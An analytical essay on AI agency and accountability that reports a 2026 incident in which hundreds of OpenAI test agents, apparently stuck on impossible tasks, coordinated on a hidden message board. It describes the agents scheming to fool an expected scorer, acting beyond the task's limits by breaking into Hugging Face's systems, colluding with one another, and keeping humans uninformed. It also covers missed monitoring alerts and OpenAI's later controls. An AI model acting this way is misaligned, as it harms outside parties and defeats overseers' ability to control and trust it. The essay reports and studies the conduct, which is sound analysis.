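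The argument concerns goals that persist in institutions as their members change, so it belongs with the nested view. But it doesn't require institutions to be agents in a strong sense. If institutions that neglect people grow faster than institutions that look after people, neglect will spread even if no institution aims at it.

Robodebt gives this argument mixed support. The department did not depend on the labour of the people it pursued, and it took years to respond to their complaints. But the harmful decisions all came from a department staffed by people, so needing human staff does not guarantee that an institution will treat people well. The remedies came from courts, public criticism and an election, after which a new government set up the Royal Commission. None of these depended on whether the economy needed Mia's work.

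Critics have doubted the wider argument too. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is sceptical that such a slow loss of control would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its users intend. People would then have capable AI advisers to warn them and help protect their interests. He worries more that a small group could deliberately use AI to take power. Another objection is that democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they no longer need. Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that nobody has tried to run a democracy in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

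They also have a good answer to Greenblatt, that advice is not the same as power. A perfectly loyal AI adviser could have told Mia in 2016 that her debt was false and the method unlawful, but she would still have needed to get the attention of a court or an official with the authority to change the method.

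## The software agents that attacked Hugging Face: many programs and the companies that answer for them

The Robodebt software applied a rule that officials had chosen, so investigators could look for the agents among the officials. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI had meant each to work alone.

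The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that it tended to adopt the agents' point of view and may have made them look better coordinated than they were.

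METR and OpenAI both describe the programs as believing, deciding and volunteering. These descriptions predict the programs' behaviour well, which is all that Dennett's intentional stance requires, but they do not settle what, if anything, was an agent in the stricter sense.

### A test that many agents could not pass

In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

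OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next day, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some had reached systems outside the test, including Hugging Face's.

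The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on this message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task (93/198 divided by 7/700).

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found that most of them were instead looking for a way to fool a scorer they expected to face. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to work out any task's flag without breaking into the program. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

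METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access or resources that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
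| Doing a job that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, the agents were clearly interested in the scorer, because they wrongly expected a check that OpenAI had not included. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

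Davidson's account of action explains one agent's choice to join surprisingly well. The agent wanted to pass the test and believed, falsely, that it first had to learn how to deceive a scorer. The account doesn't explain how hundreds of agents came to work together.

### A group with a division of labour

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder gave it a file of notes. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the new agent.

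The agents also made rules for themselves. One agent could own a shared file, and others could ask it to hold off or veto a plan. Once, an owner stopped responding after its file disappeared. A teammate looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

This resembles how the crew of the *Palau* worked out a new division of labour after their compass failed. The agents on the board also achieved things that METR thinks no single agent could have. An agent could observe the scorer only by submitting its work, but submitting ended its run, so it could never use what it learned. The group solved this by recruiting agents that had little budget left. These agents ran experiments and left the results for the others.

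Some of the recruits were reluctant. One had promised to risk its task in a different experiment but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, and it seems to have given in. But the agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer prepared one and deleted it minutes before submitting, because the risk to its own score seemed too great.

The group on the message board roughly meets List and Pettit's definition of an agent. It had a shared picture of the scorer and a shared aim of fooling it, and its members acted on both. But it had no procedure like the harbour board's, which could commit a group to a view most of its members rejected. A single veto stopped a plan to email the owner of a dataset, while another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and then went ahead. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored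 requests to pause. OpenAI concedes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why. Activity against Hugging Face dropped, and the company shut out the remaining agents on the 13th. A firm that lost its managers would normally replace them and carry on. A new coordinator did emerge on the 13th, so the group may have had some ability to recover, but it had little time to do so. For those few days the group was a better candidate for a group agent than a flock of birds, though it was much more loosely organised than a harbour board.

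### One model in many places

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. So perhaps there was only one agent, the research model, working in hundreds of places.

This would explain why agents understood one another's clipped messages with almost no context, and why they kept inventing the same things. For example, two agents separately thought of a personal mailbox, about five hours apart. The best evidence is that agents made a new message board within days after OpenAI rebuilt the affected software in early July, which had wiped an earlier board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model while the earlier board existed, and that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels.

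The shared model also affects how we should count the participants. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. Because they were copies of one model, a single training process may explain most of why they chose alike, whereas 480 people who joined a burglary would each have made a bad decision that needed its own explanation.

But the copies did not behave as one agent. Each had its own task and budget, and had only the information it had read. They argued, traded favours and once impersonated one another by accident. At least 19 of them then began signing their messages digitally so that others could check who had written them, which a single agent would have little need to do.

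Some copies also refused to take part. METR describes one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI quotes another as saying "clearly unethical. We won't." A few tried to stop private data from spreading. None of the agents told a human what was happening. METR's search found at most six that considered doing so, and some agents reported their concerns to the message board instead.

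The model's weights alone don't explain the attack. OpenAI later tested models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers, and found that their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

It is more accurate to say that the copies shared a disposition than that they were a single agent. Identical twins may share a quick temper, but they are still two people. Someone who favours the single agent could argue that people have inner conflicts as well, like Levin's dieter who hides the refrigerator key from their midnight self. But the dieter lives with the consequences of what they ate at midnight, whereas most of the copies stopped without learning what had happened to the others.

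### A stampede without a leader

Other people doubt that we should look for an agent in the software. The social scientist Hannes Cools objects in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) that talk of an AI acting on its own draws some criticism away from the company. He says people decided to switch off the safeguards, and the software followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, says in the same article that, as far as anyone can tell, the software "did this hack all by itself".

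Cools is right about the safeguards, but METR's later findings are evidence against the rest of his argument. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task.

The way agents joined better supports the idea of a process with no agent in charge. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. They found a busy board and took whichever job was free. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another had stopped because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems, but after a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the second agent's doubts disappeared from its reasoning.

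Bank runs grow in a similar way. Each withdrawal gives the next depositor a reason to withdraw, and the bank may fail even though nobody wanted it to. On the board, each message made joining look more normal to the next reader. Nobody planned the attack on 8 July, and the newcomer that sent out hundreds of assignments was not one of its main organisers.

However, the depositors in a bank run are agents even if the run itself is not. An account with no agents at all would also have to deny that the individual programs were agents. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably deny it, because nothing a program did on the board kept its own parts in existence. Several programs even accepted that they would stop running. Guard ants also die for others, but their deaths help keep a colony alive, while the programs' sacrifices only improved test scores.

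Each program was an agent by Levin's looser standard, because it worked towards a passing score, tried other routes when one was blocked, and could decline an invitation that another program accepted. The running loop of model, memory and tools is the most plausible agent behind each step, as it was with the software that booked Nadia's trip. The group explains how these steps added up, and the shared model explains why so many loops took similar ones.

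### What OpenAI knew

The company is the one candidate that could have stopped everything, and it had several warnings. OpenAI's two reports set out the sequence:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that they did not need to stop the test.
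- On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI closed some of the routes they had used, but the leaders handling the response did not grasp the importance of the board, and testing resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI had software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI instead learned that it was the source of the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

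As with Robodebt, some people in the organisation had the information, but the people in charge did not act. OpenAI seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions for blaming a group. It chose to run risky tests with fewer safeguards, it had evidence that agents were escaping their limits, and it could have stopped them. This also leaves little room for a responsibility gap. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face, but after June it was foreseeable that they would break out of the test again. It would be unfair to put most of the blame on whoever was on call on 27 June, because they may not have heard what another team saw in May.

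OpenAI has accepted much of this. It says that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Its technical report says only that those signals "could have" led to one, and attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

Later discoveries make it harder to believe the events were so rare. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun testing the site on 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers thought the activity went beyond what the company had described. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

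OpenAI has since locked away the research model and delayed its largest training runs. It has put more barriers between its tests and the internet, and it requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning when they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

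These measures can be taken without deciding whether the individual copies or the group acted. Retraining changes the copies' shared disposition, and distrust of other agents' orders makes it harder for a group to form. The barriers should help in either case.

In September 2026 US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that this wider inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the breach can't have prompted it. Neither investigation is a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

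### How the law decides who pays

Courts and legislatures have already encountered the argument that software should be responsible for its own actions. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not accept such claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

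In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

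The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault and would still hold if chatbots turned out to be agents. Air Canada would normally also have had to pay if a human employee had given Moffatt the same careless advice.

A California law known as AB 316 has barred this argument since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This applies even if the system did act autonomously, but defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, the two sides would probably argue about the warnings of May and June, and the court would not need to decide whether the swarm had a mind.

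The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. If a defective product injures people or damages their property or personal data, its manufacturer has to compensate them, even if the manufacturer was not careless. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability merely because its product has changed its own behaviour.

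The directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if it had applied in July, because only individual people can claim under it and OpenAI never put the research model on the market. This leaves a gap for companies harmed by somebody else's internal tests, though they can still sue for negligence.

None of these rules requires a theory of agency, because each identifies a person or company by its relation to the software, such as running the website or making the product. But they assume that such a party exists and can pay, which would not be true for a program that rented its own computers and had no owner anyone could find.

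### Should software be a legal person?

A legal person can have rights and duties of its own without having a mind. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the same status to the Whanganui River. That year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission did not propose such a law.

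The practical argument for making an AI system a legal person is that it could help victims get compensation. Several companies may train, adapt and operate one system, and a victim may be unable to show which of them was at fault. If the system were a legal person with its own insurance, the victim could claim against it and leave the companies to argue about who should pay. But a legislature can get the same result without making the system a legal person, by requiring the developer or operator to buy insurance, as many countries require of car owners.

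In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the more ambitious argument that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. The systems would then have something to lose, and cooperating with people might serve their goals better than fighting them. The Hugging Face agents offer a little support for this, because they made promises to one another and sometimes kept them to their own disadvantage. However, they were trying to get a passing score, and money would be of little use to a program that runs for only a few days.

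The main objection to legal personhood for AI systems is that it could protect the companies. In 2017 Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. A developer might register each risky system as a separate person with almost no assets, and a victim who won in court would collect little. Punishment would not deter such a system either, unless it cared about losing money or being switched off. Some American states have ruled out AI personhood. Utah, for example, passed a law in 2024 forbidding its public bodies to recognise an AI system as a legal person.

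A court would also have to know which thing was the legal person. It could be any of the 1,200 short-lived programs, the model that most of them ran on, or a message board whose leading members disappeared within days. A legislature could choose one, as it does when it sets the rules for registering a company. The most practical choice would be something that lasts and has some value.

In many countries, maritime law already lets a person with a claim arising from a collision sue the ship itself, and the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. The closest equivalent to the ship here would be the research model. It may well be valuable, but a court that sold it to compensate Hugging Face would put it back into use.
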